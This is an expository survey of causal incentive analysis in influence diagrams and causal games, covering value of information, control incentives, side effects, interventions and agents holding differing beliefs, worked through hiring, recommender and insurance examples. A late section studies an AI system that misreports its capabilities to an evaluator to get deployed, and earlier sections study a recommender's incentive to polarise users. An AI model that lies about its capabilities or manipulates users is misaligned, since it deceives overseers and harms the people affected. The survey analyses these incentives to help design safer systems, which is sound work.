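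The graph test for an incentive to know a variable is to add an information edge from the variable to the decision and check whether the new observation is ignorable. This works because an observation can help only if it gives the agent new information about a utility that the decision can affect. The test does not apply to variables downstream of the decision, since the added edge would create a cycle.

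Soundness follows directly from d-separation. Completeness needs a further argument, because two variables can depend on each other without giving the agent any reason to choose differently. For any graph where the test is positive, Everitt and colleagues (2021) therefore show how to choose numbers that make the observation necessary for an optimal choice. They also point out that a 1999 proof overlooked this difficulty.

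An agent has a response incentive on a variable if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some change in the variable would change the decision under the same policy. To test for this, one removes the edges from all ignorable observations and looks for a directed path from the variable to the decision. This works because a change can affect the decision only through something the agent observes, and an optimal policy does not need the ignorable observations. The system that recommends posts has a response incentive on the user's original opinions, because they affect the model's guess.

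Another example from the same paper shows how these two incentives can differ. A university uses a program to predict applicants' grades. In the graph, race affects which high school an applicant attends, the school affects the applicant's education, and education affects the grade. The program observes the applicant's high school and gender, and gender is assumed to have no effect on grades.

Knowing an applicant's race would not improve this program's predictions, because race is relevant to the grade only through the high school, which the program already observes. The program still has a response incentive on race, because an applicant of another race might have gone to a different school and received a different prediction. It has no response incentive on gender, which it observes but can ignore.

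If the university hides the high school from the program, the response incentive on race disappears. But race now has value of information, so the program would use race if it gained access to it, for instance through another observation that correlates with race.

A decision is counterfactually unfair if changing a sensitive attribute, such as race, would have changed the decision. Everitt and colleagues (2021) prove that all optimal policies are unfair in this sense exactly when the agent has a response incentive on the attribute. Checking only which variables the program would benefit from observing would therefore miss the unfairness in the original design.

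### Wanting control and being able to use it

The value of control of a variable is how much more utility the agent could attain if it could also choose the rule that governs that variable. The test for this value again removes the edges from ignorable observations, then checks for a directed path from the variable to the agent's utility. Control has value only if it can affect the utility, and it cannot do so through an observation the agent has no use for.

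Controlling a variable can be useful because it can make the variable more informative. The recommender would benefit from controlling the model's guess because it could make the guess accurate, which would raise the recommender's average to 8 clicks. Forcing the guess to be "left" for every user would be useless because the guess would then carry no information about the user.

Value of information and value of control often coincide, but they can differ because information can flow against the direction of an arrow, whereas influence flows only along it. Everitt and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a program that recommends calorie intake. Observing that a person's gym clothes are dirty could reveal exercise that the step tracker missed, but dirtying the clothes would not make the person fitter. The skill of the tracker's designer, on the other hand, has value of control but no value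 of information if the program already observes the tracker's firmware. Observing the skill would then add nothing useful, but a better designer would have built a better tracker.

A variable can have value of control even if the agent has no way to control it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always benefit from being able to make its opponent resign immediately, even when it cannot do so. Predicting what an agent will try to do requires a narrower concept.

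This is the instrumental control incentive, which an agent has on a variable if it can gain utility by influencing that variable through its decision. One can imagine splitting the decision in two, so that one copy affects the world only through the variable X and the other copy has all the remaining effects. The agent has the incentive if changing the first copy would change its expected utility. Formally, there must be an alternative decision d and an observation o for which every optimal policy gives

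E[U with X as it would be under d | o] ≠ E[U | o]

A graph allows an incentive to control a variable X exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through X to the agent's utility. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the utility.

If the posts in the example followed the model's guess but users had the opinions they would have after seeing a mixture, nobody would be polarised and the average would fall from 6.6 clicks to 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. The other 2.4 clicks come from changing people's opinions, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on those opinions.

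| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | 1.4 | Yes | 1.4 | No |
| Model's guess | 2.1 | Yes | 1.4 | No |
| Influenced opinions | Not defined | No | 1.4 | Yes |
| Clicks | Not defined | No | 3.4 | Yes |

### Side effects

Suppose the designers reward the system for the clicks it would get if the user's opinions stayed as they were. This is a path-specific objective, a type of remedy for unwanted incentives. No path now leads from the posts through the influenced opinions to the system's utility, so the instrumental control incentive on opinions is gone. But following the model's guess still earns 4.2, while a mixture earns only 4. The system therefore still shows partisan posts and polarises four users in five, although it gains nothing from the polarisation.

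*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) introduces the impact incentive to cover such cases. The definition requires a baseline policy, such as showing everyone a mixture, and a measure of distance between outcomes. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves the variable more than a threshold distance from its baseline value, whether or not the agent benefits from the change.

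The graph test is positive if the variable and at least one of the agent's utility nodes are both downstream of the decision. The agent then has a reason to prefer some actions to others, and its choice can affect the variable even if the variable never affects the utility. (Carey's printed definition requires the variable not to be downstream of the decision. This must be a slip, because his theorem and its proof require the opposite.)

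Whether the side effect occurs depends on the model's accuracy and the rewards. If the model were right only 70% of the time, following it would earn 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8 under the new reward. The system would then prefer the mixture and polarise nobody, so in this example improving the model makes the side effect worse.

Designers could instead penalise the system for moving opinions away from the baseline. Carey notes that this brings back an instrumental control incentive, because the system now benefits from keeping opinions where they were. He considers a penalty suitable if the designers want the system to resist any drift in a variable, including drift that other people cause. If they object only to deliberate manipulation by the system, removing the incentive is enough, and users remain free to develop new interests.

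### When other agents make decisions too

The simplest way to apply these tests to a game is to fix the decision rules of every agent but one. The other agents' decisions become chance nodes, and the remaining agent faces a single-agent decision problem. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* treats a human supervisor this way. The human suggests actions to an AI system according to a fixed policy, and the test shows that these suggestions can be valuable to the system because they may carry information about its reward.

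If a test is negative when the other decisions are treated as chance nodes, the incentive is absent whatever fixed rules govern those decisions. Carey proves this for several decisions by one agent, and the same argument applies when the decisions belong to different agents. If the test is positive, the incentive may exist under some rules and not under others.

The hiring game shows how much the rules matter. For each of its three equilibria, the table shows the company's expected payoff and what that payoff would be if the algorithm observed more or less but the workers did not change their rule.

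| | Only hard workers study | Nobody studies | A third of hard workers study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm sees degrees only | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Algorithm also sees temperament | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Algorithm sees neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When nobody studies, seeing temperament directly is worth 1 to the company, because the algorithm can then reject the lazy workers. When only hard workers study, it is worth nothing, because the degree already reveals temperament. In that equilibrium the algorithm still has a response incentive on temperament, as the grade predictor does on race.

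In the third equilibrium, degrees are informative but have no value to the company. Every graduate is a hard worker, but hiring everybody is just as profitable as distinguishing between applicants.

The worker's incentives also depend on the equilibrium. If the algorithm hires only graduates, a hard worker with a degree gets 3, but would get −1 if the algorithm treated them as having no degree. The worker therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the hiring decision. A lazy worker has this incentive too, because being treated as a graduate would bring a job worth 4. But getting a degree would lower a lazy worker's payoff by 5, so lazy workers don't get one.

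If nobody studies and the algorithm hires everyone, including graduates, a degree has no effect on hiring and the incentive disappears. It returns if the algorithm would reject any graduate who applied, since a worker could then lose a job by studying. The incentive means only that the worker's influence over hiring matters to the worker, who in this case does best by not getting a degree.

### When the others adapt

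So far the workers' rule has stayed the same whatever the algorithm can see. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, question this assumption because most of these incentives are defined by a hypothetical change, such as giving an agent a new observation, and other agents who know about the change may adapt to it. The exception is response incentives, which concern changes that come after every agent has chosen a policy.

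Suppose that the hiring algorithm initially cannot observe who has a degree, so nobody studies. If the workers still don't study after the algorithm is allowed to observe degrees, the observation is worth nothing to the company. But if the workers know about the change, the hard-working ones may go to university, and the company's payoff may rise from 0.5 to 1.5. This gain comes entirely from the change in the workers' behaviour, and it is not guaranteed, because nobody studying is still an equilibrium.

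An observation may also benefit someone other than the observer. When only hard workers study, the company gains nothing from observing temperament directly. But hard workers who knew that the algorithm could observe it would no longer need a degree, so their payoff would rise from 3 to 4.

Extra information can hurt the agent that receives it. If the second taxi in the taxi game cannot see where the first has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which the first goes to the cheap hotel and the second goes to the expensive one and earns 5. If the second taxi can see the first, and the first knows this, the first does better to take the expensive hotel, leaving the second to go elsewhere and earn 3. The second taxi therefore earns 2 less when it can see, if we exclude equilibria that rely on empty threats. In a single-agent setting, extra information cannot hurt the agent, because the agent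 can ignore it.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues also describe a case where the single-agent test misses an incentive. In a common form of machine learning, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" scores them. The actor is trained to get high scores, and the critic is trained to make its scores match the rewards that follow. With the critic's scores fixed, no path leads from the action through the state of the world to the actor's utility, so the test finds no instrumental control incentive on the state.

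But suppose that opening a door earns a reward of 10 and waiting earns 2. The critic learns to score opening the door higher, so the actor opens it. If the rewards were swapped, the critic would learn the new scores and the actor would wait. Because the critic's scores adapt to the rewards, the actor behaves as if it wanted to bring about whichever state is rewarded more.

Carey finds the same problem with a program that learns to estimate each action's reward and then picks the action with the highest estimate. The program has an instrumental control incentive on the future state of its environment if one models all of it as the agent, but not if one models only the part that picks the highest estimate. Adding the estimating part to the graph as a second agent does not change the result of the test. Whether the analysis finds an incentive can therefore depend on what one counts as an agent.

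According to Everitt, Fox and colleagues, the tests for a single decision are safe to use if no other agent would adapt its policy to the hypothetical change. In the hiring game, this might hold if applicants don't know what the algorithm can see.

### The value of knowing another agent's rule

Strategic relevance is closely related to value of information. Everitt and colleagues (2019) point out that if one adds another agent's decision rule to the graph as a parent of that agent's decision, the decision is strategically relevant when observing the rule has value. The graphical tests for strategic relevance and value of information are also identical.

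Calculating this value requires an assumption about how likely each of the other agent's possible rules is. Suppose the hiring algorithm considers it equally likely that only hard workers study and that nobody does. Hiring an applicant without a degree then loses money on average, so the algorithm's best rule is to hire only graduates, which earns the company ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0 = 0.75. If the algorithm knew which rule the workers followed, it could hire everybody when nobody studies and earn ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1. Knowing the workers' rule is therefore worth 0.25.

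The two concepts can differ in a particular game because of ties. Suppose a lazy recruit earns the company 0 instead of costing it 2. If only hard workers study, hiring only graduates is one of several optimal rules. If nobody studies, that rule is no longer optimal, so by Koller and Milch's definition the algorithm's decision relies on the worker's. But hiring everybody is optimal in both cases, so the algorithm would gain nothing by learning the workers' rule.

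### Influencing another agent's decision

Manipulation, signalling and revealing-denying all require a directed path from the agent's decision through another agent's decision to the first agent's utility. The test for an instrumental control incentive on the other agent's decision requires only this path, so the test is positive whenever one of these patterns is present.

The converse does not hold, because the patterns also require the other agent to have a reason to respond. If a buyer habitually buys cars from sellers who wear ties, the seller has an instrumental control incentive on the purchase, but none of the patterns is present. When only half of the cars are sound, the buyer loses 1 per purchase on average, so this habit cannot be part of an equilibrium. The single-agent test allows any fixed behaviour by the buyer, including this habit.

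An instrumental control incentive also does not show why the other agent responds. In the hiring game, the worker has the same path to the job whether the degree works by signalling or by manipulation.

The patterns can explain why an agent cares about its decision overall, while an instrumental control incentive concerns a single route by which the decision has an effect. In the equilibrium where a third of the hard workers study, a degree raises a hard worker's chance of being hired from three quarters to certainty, which adds ¼ × 4 = 1 to the worker's expected payoff. Studying itself lowers that payoff by the same amount, so the worker is indifferent between studying and not studying, but still has an instrumental control incentive on the hiring decision.

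In the graph above, the user makes no decisions, so the system that recommends posts cannot manipulate the user in Pfeffer and Gal's sense, even though it gains by changing the user's opinions. If clicking is instead the user's decision, and the user's opinions affect how much they enjoy a post, the manipulation pattern appears, because the posts change what the user stands to gain from clicking.

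An instrumental control incentive is easier to apply to people because it requires only a prediction of how they will behave. The patterns explain more about their behaviour, but only if people respond for the reasons represented in the graph.

### Several decisions by one agent

When an agent makes several decisions, its incentives at one decision can depend on the others. Carey's example is a lock with two dials that opens only if both are set to 9. If the agent has set the first dial to 9, it has an instrumental control incentive on the position of the second, but if it has set the first to 8, the second dial's position doesn't affect whether the lock opens.

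*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, by van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, gives the first complete test for value of information with several decisions. The test removes ignorable edges one at a time until none are left. If the edge from a chance node to a decision survives, then for some choice of probabilities and utilities the agent loses utility without that observation. Earlier researchers had proved that the test is sound.

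Completeness is harder to prove when the agent makes more than one decision, because it can sometimes do at a later decision what it could have done at an earlier one. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 1 if its final choice matches a random bit X. If it can see X at both decisions, it can ignore X at the first and match it at the second. The proof therefore has to give each decision a task that the agent cannot complete at any other decision.

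A simplified version of their construction uses two envelopes, numbered 0 and 1, each containing a random bit. At the first decision, the agent opens one of them. At the second, it sees X and the contents of the open envelope, then names an envelope and states which bit is in it. It gets 1 if the statement is true and another 1 if the number of the named envelope is X. An agent that sees X at the first decision can open envelope X and always earn 2. An agent that first sees X at the second decision will have opened the other envelope half of the time. It then does best to name envelope X and guess the bit, which earns 1.5 on average, so its overall average is ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75.

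The theorem does not cover an agent's memory of its own earlier decisions. In the two-button game, the test is positive for remembering the first press, but remembering it doesn't raise the highest utility the agent can attain, because an agent that plans to press right twice can do so without memory.

The theorem also requires the diagram to be soluble, or to have sufficient recall, which means that the agent's decisions must not rely on one another in a cycle. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024), which is also a chapter of Carey's thesis, addresses diagrams that fail this condition. It shows that an observation can be valuable in many of the graphs where the best existing test cannot rule this out. There is still no complete test for all diagrams.

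Nobody appears to have published a complete criterion for these incentives in games with several agents. Everitt and colleagues announced a second part of their 2019 paper that would cover such games, but van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt still listed this as future work in 2022. Hammond and colleagues (2023) called this extension an important next step because many proposals for safe AI involve several agents. Carey again left the problem open in 2024.

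Carey expects the results for several agents to differ from the single-agent ones. If the other agents must play an equilibrium, they can no longer behave in some of the ways that the current tests allow for, so a new test should rule out more incentives. It might also find incentives that the current tests miss, because agents who know one another's policies can respond to them in ways that no arrow in the original graph represents.

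## Predicting what happens when a game is changed

The single-agent tests for incentives are reliable only if no other agent would adapt to the imagined change. Anyone planning a real change, such as banning workers from going to university, needs to know who would adapt and how. They also need to know what the change would do if nobody adapted, and an ordinary MAID doesn't always provide even this information.

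The arrows in a MAID only have to produce the right probabilities, so they need not stand for causes. Suppose we add school grades to the hiring game, and hard-working pupils tend to get better grades. An arrow from temperament to grades fits this, but so does an arrow from grades to temperament, because with suitable tables both give the same joint probabilities. If a school then gave everyone top marks, the first graph would predict no change in temperament, while the second would predict more hard workers.

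In 2023, Hammond and colleagues introduced causal games to remove this ambiguity. A causal game is a MAID whose arrows also give the right probabilities when somebody sets a variable from outside, whatever policies the agents follow. Setting Y to the value y, written do(Y = y), replaces Y's table with one that gives y for certain and leaves every other table alone. The probability of any state of affairs in which Y = y is then

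P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(Y = y)) = the product of P(v | parents of v) over all variables except Y

### Prediction, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels, each of which requires a more detailed model than the one before. In the equilibrium where only hard workers study and the algorithm hires only graduates, three similar questions about a worker's payoff have different answers:

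- Prediction: a worker has a degree. What payoff should we expect? Only hard workers study, so the answer is 4 − 1 = 3.
- Intervention: somebody picks a worker at random and makes them study, and the algorithm's rule stays the same. What payoff should we expect? The worker gets the job but may be lazy, so the answer is ½ × 3 + ½ × (−1) = 1.
- Counterfactual: a worker has no degree. What would they have got with one? Only lazy workers have no degree, so the answer is −1.

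A MAID is enough for the prediction. The intervention requires a causal game, because making somebody study removes the arrow from temperament to the degree, so the degree is no longer evidence of hard work. The counterfactual requires a still more detailed model, because it uses an observation to learn about the worker's temperament and then changes the degree.

### Adding the rules to the graph

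A causal game doesn't show how agents would adapt to a change, so Hammond and colleagues extend it to a mechanised graph, which takes two steps to draw.

The first step is to give every variable an extra parent that represents what governs it. For a decision, this parent is the decision rule, and for any other variable, it is the table of probabilities or payoffs. This adds five nodes to the hiring game: Π1 and Π2 for the decision rules of the worker and the algorithm, ΘX for the share of hard workers, and ΘU1 and ΘU2 for the two payoff tables.

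The second step adds arrows into the rule nodes. The test for strategic relevance, extended to tables, shows which rules and tables can affect the best rule at each decision:

- ΘU1 → Π1 and Π2 → Π1: the worker needs to know what a degree costs and whom the algorithm hires.
- ΘX → Π2, ΘU2 → Π2 and Π1 → Π2: the company needs to know how common hard workers are, what each type is worth and who studies.

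An arrow now represents strategic relevance, running from the rule that matters to the rule that depends on it. The original graph has no cycles, but these arrows form one between Π1 and Π2.

The arrows in the graph also depend on what one assumes about the agents. If agents only have to play best responses, the graph needs an extra arrow, ΘX → Π1, because the share of hard workers affects which rules count as best responses. For example, if there were no lazy workers, any instruction for lazy workers would be optimal, since nobody would ever use it. The arrow disappears if agents must also choose well in situations that never occur.

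Hammond and colleagues attach a "rationality relation" to each rule node. It lists the rules that the agent might choose, given the rules and tables that point to the node. The list can contain several rules because of ties. A policy profile that satisfies all these relations is a rational outcome. If agents play best responses and make one decision each, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria. A modeller can also assume less capable agents, such as ones that accept any rule within a small distance of the best.

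### Before or after the agents settle their policies

Suppose the agents are in the equilibrium where only hard workers study, and the company and a worker each get an average payoff of 1.5. Now suppose studying is banned.

If the ban comes after both sides have settled their policies, it is an intervention on the decision D1. It cuts the arrows into D1 and leaves the algorithm's rule unchanged. The algorithm still rejects anyone without a degree, and now nobody has one, so the company and the workers all get 0.

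If the company knows about the ban before it chooses the algorithm's rule, the ban is an intervention on the rule node Π1. It fixes the workers' rule at "never study" and cuts the arrows into Π1, but the arrow from Π1 to Π2 remains, so the company chooses the algorithm's rule in response to the ban. An applicant without a degree is now worth 0.5 on average, so the algorithm hires everyone. The company earns 0.5 and each worker earns 4.

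Hammond and colleagues call the two cases post-policy and pre-policy interventions. One computes a post-policy effect by solving the game and then changing it, and a pre-policy effect by doing these steps in the reverse order. The cases differ in what agents know when they choose their policies, not in the order of moves in the game. For example, a ban is post-policy for a company that has never heard of it, even if the ban is old.

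An intervention can also impose a rule that nobody would choose. Hammond and colleagues consider a lottery that sends half of all workers to university regardless of temperament. No equilibrium contains this rule, so it makes no sense to ask what to predict after observing it, but we can still ask what happens if a government introduces it. If the company knows about the lottery, degrees carry no information about temperament and the algorithm hires everyone. With the payoffs used here, a degree lowers a worker's payoff by 3 on average and half of the workers get one, so the average worker receives 4 − 1.5 = 2.5.

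### Several equilibria give several answers

The effect of the ban also depends on which equilibrium the agents were in. Each cell of this table lists the company's expected payoff, then the average worker's.

| Equilibrium before the ban | No ban | Ban after policies are settled | Ban known beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only hard workers study | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 4 |
| Nobody studies | 0.5 and 4 | 0.5 and 4 | 0.5 and 4 |
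| A third of hard workers study | 0.5 and 3 | 0.375 and 3 | 0.5 and 4 |

A ban known beforehand therefore lowers the company's payoff by 1 or leaves it unchanged, and raises the average worker's payoff by 2.5, 1 or nothing. Hammond and colleagues see no general reason to favour one equilibrium, so they define the answer to a causal question as a set of values, one for each rational outcome. One can then report the highest and lowest values, or ask whether something is true in every equilibrium or in at least one. Someone with a view on how likely each equilibrium is can also average the values.

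Bounds are useful for judging a proposed change. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) uses the demanding criterion that the worst equilibrium after the change must be at least as good as the best one before it. The ban known beforehand meets this criterion for workers but not for the company. Workers get 4 in every equilibrium after the ban and never got more than 4 before it.

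The set of answers can be wide, because an intervention can create situations that never arise in equilibrium. When nobody studies, the algorithm can have any rule for graduates. If somebody then secretly makes a random worker study, the worker gets −3 on average when the algorithm rejects graduates, 1 when it hires them, and something in between when it randomises. Hammond and colleagues ask the same question with slightly different payoffs. The equilibria they list allow any answer from −1.5 to 3.5, but they print only the end points. In this game, answers vary less when they are predictions from seeing a graduate, because that observation rules out the equilibrium in which nobody studies, and a graduate gets 3 in both of the others.

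To get a single answer, a modeller has to assume which equilibrium the agents reach. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) makes a selection rule part of the model. The modeller can then change a variable, a payoff, the set of players or the selection rule itself, and solve the game again. The effect of the change is well defined if the changed game has only one solution, and the paper proves that this is the case when the agents' reactions to one another die down. For example, suppose that each of two firms raises its price by half of any increase by the other. If a tax adds 1 to the first firm's price, the second adds 0.5, the first adds another 0.25, and so on, until the prices have risen by 4/3 and 2/3. The hiring game before the ban doesn't settle to one solution in this way, so the modeller would need a selection rule to choose a row of the table.

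*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) replaces the rationality relations with functions, so each rule node has exactly one value for given values of its parents. This removes ties, but there may still be several solutions, because the rules in a cycle can be consistent with each other in more than one way.

### What would have happened otherwise

Hammond and colleagues answer counterfactual questions with structural causal games, in which every variable is a fixed function of its parents and of a background variable that contains all its randomness. One first uses what actually happened to update the probabilities of the background variables, then makes the hypothetical change and works out the result. For the worker without a degree, the first step shows that the worker is lazy, and making the change and working out the result gives the payoff of −1.

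This becomes harder when agents randomise. Suppose the algorithm hires three quarters of applicants without degrees, and it hired a particular applicant. The probability that it would have hired the same person if its rule had been to hire only half depends on how it randomises. If it draws one number between 0 and 1 and, under either rule, hires whenever the number is below the required share, the probability is 2/3. If it makes a separate draw for each possible rule, the probability is 1/2. Nobody could tell these two algorithms apart by watching whom they hire. Unless the modeller knows more about how an agent randomises, Hammond and colleagues assume separate draws for every rule and every observation.

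We must also decide how much of the actual equilibrium carries over to the hypothetical world. If the change comes after policies are settled, all of it does. If agents can respond, we could recompute every rule, or keep the rules that the change cannot affect. Suppose Bob doesn't care whether he calls a tree doctor, and we know his rule is never to call one. His choice of rule doesn't depend on any other decision, so if we keep unaffected rules, he still wouldn't have called had Alice's rule been to poison the tree. If we recompute everything, he might have. Keeping unaffected rules makes better use of the evidence, but Hammond and colleagues mostly recompute everything because it is simpler and closer to earlier work.

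### Comparing possible changes

A designer can use this method to compare changes before making any of them. In the hiring game, the company could publicly commit to hiring only graduates. This fixes Π2 and breaks the cycle between the rules. Hard workers then do best to study and lazy workers do best not to, so the company gets 1.5 whichever equilibrium the agents were in before.

A tax on degrees changes ΘU1. Hard workers would still study to get the job as long as the tax is below 3. A subsidy of more than 1 would make it worthwhile for lazy workers to study too, so the equilibrium in which only hard workers study would no longer exist.

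A regulator could also hide degrees from the algorithm by removing the arrow D1 → D2. The arrow Π1 → Π2 also disappears, because the workers' rule no longer affects what the algorithm can infer. The algorithm hires everyone, nobody studies, and the payoffs are the same as under a ban known beforehand. This outcome assumes that workers know about the change. If only the company knows, hard workers keep studying for degrees that the algorithm cannot see, and the average worker gets 3.5 instead of 4. A rule that requires the company to disclose what its algorithm observes would therefore be worth 0.5 to the average worker.

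Hammond and colleagues' own example is the UK home insurance market, where insurers attracted new customers with low prices and charged them more when they renewed. The regulator proposed banning different prices for new and existing customers, and expected customers to benefit. The model has two insurers, and 60% of customers start with the first. A policy costs an insurer £206 and is worth £296 to the customer. Switching costs £38 for 72% of customers, and the others never switch. The ban removes the arrows from a customer's current insurer to the two prices, and the insurers know about it in advance.

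Hammond and colleagues calculate that renewing customers pay £244 before the ban and £288 or £250 after it, depending on their insurer. The average customer's gain from being insured falls from £52 to about £23. If switching also became free, both insurers would charge £224 and the gain would rise to £72.

However, the prices after the ban are not an equilibrium of the model as described. When the first insurer charges £288 and the second £250, the first insurer's customers who can switch are indifferent between staying and leaving. If they stay, the second insurer can attract them all by charging £249, which would roughly double its profit. If they leave, the first insurer can keep them by charging £287. The example shows how to use a causal game to analyse a policy question, but its figures are not good evidence about what the ban would do.

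### Changes that only some agents know about

Hiding degrees without telling the workers is partly pre-policy and partly post-policy, because the workers cannot adapt to the change but the other side can. Mishra and colleagues extend causal games to such cases. They build every change from four operations: replacing what determines a variable, replacing what determines a rule or table, adding a variable, and removing one. It is easy to prove that these operations can produce any change, because one can always add every variable of the new game, remove every variable of the old one, and then specify how the agents choose.

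Their treatment of who knows what is more useful. They show that the changes can always be ordered so that each agent settles its policy at a stage where the game is exactly as that agent believes it to be. At each stage, their algorithm solves the game, fixes the policies of the agents who will learn nothing further, and makes the next changes. It can also undo a change later, to represent an agent that believes in a change that never took effect. If a stage has several equilibria, the algorithm picks one at random, so a single run gives one possible answer without bounding the range of answers.

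Mishra and colleagues apply this to commitment, using a game in which a leader chooses top or bottom and a follower chooses left or right at the same time. The leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 and 1 | 4 and 0 |
| Bottom | 1 and 0 | 3 and 2 |

Top is always better for the leader, so the follower chooses left and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to bottom and the follower knows this, the follower chooses right, and both do better: the leader gets 3 and the follower gets 2. If the leader commits to tossing a coin, the follower still chooses right, and the leader gets 3.5 on average. The best commitment is to play top two thirds of the time, which gives the leader about 3.67 if the follower chooses right when indifferent. The follower then gets only about 0.67, less than without any commitment.

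The commitment helps the leader only if the follower knows about it. If the leader secretly commits to bottom, the follower still chooses left, and the leader gets 1, which is less than with no commitment. Mishra and colleagues say the leader gets 2, but this contradicts the payoffs they give for the game.

In another of their examples, a reward for staying silent increases the average total prison sentence. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, each serve one year if both stay silent and two years if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years. Now suppose both go free if both stay silent, but only Alice knows about the change. Staying silent can now be a best response for her, while Bob still confesses. If she stays silent half of the time, their combined sentence averages 4.5 years instead of 4. This increase depends on Alice treating her two options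 as equally good. Confessing is never worse for her and is better if Bob confesses, so trembling-hand perfection would rule out her silence.

Mishra and colleagues also ask how many variables a designer must alter to make one rule irrelevant to another, whatever the payoffs. In the hiring game, altering one variable is enough to make the workers' rule irrelevant to the algorithm, for instance by assigning degrees by lottery. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts pre-policy interventions to agents that learn by trial and error, to guide them towards an outcome the designer wants when they have trouble coordinating.

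### Software and larger models

PyCID, the Python library that also searches for reasoning patterns, can do many of these calculations. Given a graph and its tables, it computes Nash equilibria, and users can then intervene on the game and recompute the agents' expected utilities. It can find equilibria by converting the MAID into a game tree and passing the tree to Gambit, a standard solver, or by solving the MAID's subgames one at a time, which Hammond and colleagues found to be much faster. Large games remain difficult. Mishra and colleagues say their algorithm is intractable in general and practical only when there are few agents and actions and the graph is sparse.

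Another way to handle larger systems is to build them from smaller models. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) defines models with open inputs, which are variables that have no table until another model supplies their values. In one example, a person decides how much to spend in each of two periods. The model of the first period produces savings, and the model of the second takes savings as an input. The best choice in the second period is to spend everything, so one can solve that model for every possible level of savings and record how much utility each level brings. One can then solve the first model using only this record, without the details of the second.

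A structural causal decision process repeats such a model over time and discounts later payoffs. The model can include the agent's memory, so the agent need not form its beliefs rationally, and remembering more can reduce its payoff. These models have only one agent so far, and Benthall and Lujan leave games and algorithms for finding their equilibria to future work.

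## Agents that hold different beliefs about the game

In almost every game so far, all the agents know the same graph, probabilities and payoffs. They also know that the others know them, and so on without end, which game theorists call common knowledge. An agent may be unable to see a worker's temperament or an opponent's card, but it is never wrong about who can see what. The only exception was Mishra and colleagues' method for changes that some agents don't know about.

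Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, show how differing beliefs can cause problems, using the example of an AI system that misunderstands its own evaluation. The system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities with probability 0.9. It knows its capability level and reports it as high or low, truthfully or not. A human evaluator sees both the report and the true capabilities, then decides whether to deploy the system. The system gets 1 if it is deployed and −1 otherwise. The evaluator gets 1 for deploying a system that told the truth, −5 for deploying one that lied and 0 for not deploying.

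The evaluator should deploy the system exactly when its report is true, so the system should tell the truth, and both then get 1. But the system believes that this is a test for dangerous capabilities. In the game it has in mind, the evaluator sees only the report, and gets 1 for deploying a system with low capabilities and −5 for deploying one with high capabilities. The system therefore always reports low capabilities and expects the evaluator to deploy it. In reality, the evaluator does so only in the nine cases out of ten where the report happens to be true. The system gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, and the evaluator gets 0.9. (Foxabbott and colleagues write that the evaluator never deploys such a system, but with their numbers this is true only if its capabilities are high.)

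This outcome is not an equilibrium of either game. In the real game, the system would do better to tell the truth. In the imagined game, the evaluator cannot compare the report with the truth.

The search for reasoning patterns also gives different results on the two graphs. In the real game, the system's decision has the manipulation pattern, because the report affects what the evaluator gains by deploying the system. In the imagined game, only the system's capabilities affect that gain, so manipulation is absent. Signalling is absent too, because the system gains from being deployed whatever its capabilities are, so its report carries no information about them. An evaluator who understood this would ignore the report and deploy the system anyway, for an average gain of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, and the system would gain nothing by lying.

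The system has a reason to lie only if it believes the evaluator takes reports at face value. Its reason therefore depends on its beliefs about the evaluator's beliefs, and neither graph represents this.

### The common prior assumption

In the 1960s, John Harsanyi modeled players who are uncertain about each other's payoffs and beliefs by giving each player a "type", which contains all their private information. Manea's lecture slides *Bayesian Games* define a Bayesian game as one in which players know their own types but not necessarily anyone else's, and each type has its own beliefs about whatever the player doesn't know. The game has a common prior if all these beliefs come from a single probability distribution, which each player updates on learning their own type. One can then treat the types as a chance event at the start of an ordinary game, where each player observes only part of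 the outcome of that event.

Under a common prior, two agents can hold different beliefs only if they have observed different things. This assumption fits card players, who see different hands, but not an AI system that is simply mistaken about the purpose of a test.

Assuming a common prior makes games much easier to represent. Antos and Pfeffer accept the assumption for some situations, but not for agents from different backgrounds who have had no chance to reach agreement through repeated contact. Foxabbott and colleagues add a mathematical objection from a textbook by Maschler, Solan and Zamir. Among all possible combinations of beliefs, those with a common prior have measure zero, so a combination picked at random would almost certainly lack one. Agents that learn from the same world do not form their beliefs at random, however, which weakens this objection.

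Some well-known results also depend on the assumption. According to Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, one is Robert Aumann's claim that correlated equilibrium, the concept behind the traffic light example, expresses what it means for players to be rational in the Bayesian sense.

### Linking separate models of the game

*Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2014; first appeared in 2008) represents each view of the game as a separate MAID, called a block. An extra chance node in a block gives the probabilities that one agent assigns to the blocks another agent may be using to make a decision. In some blocks, the decision can be replaced with a fixed rule, which represents an opponent who acts out of habit.

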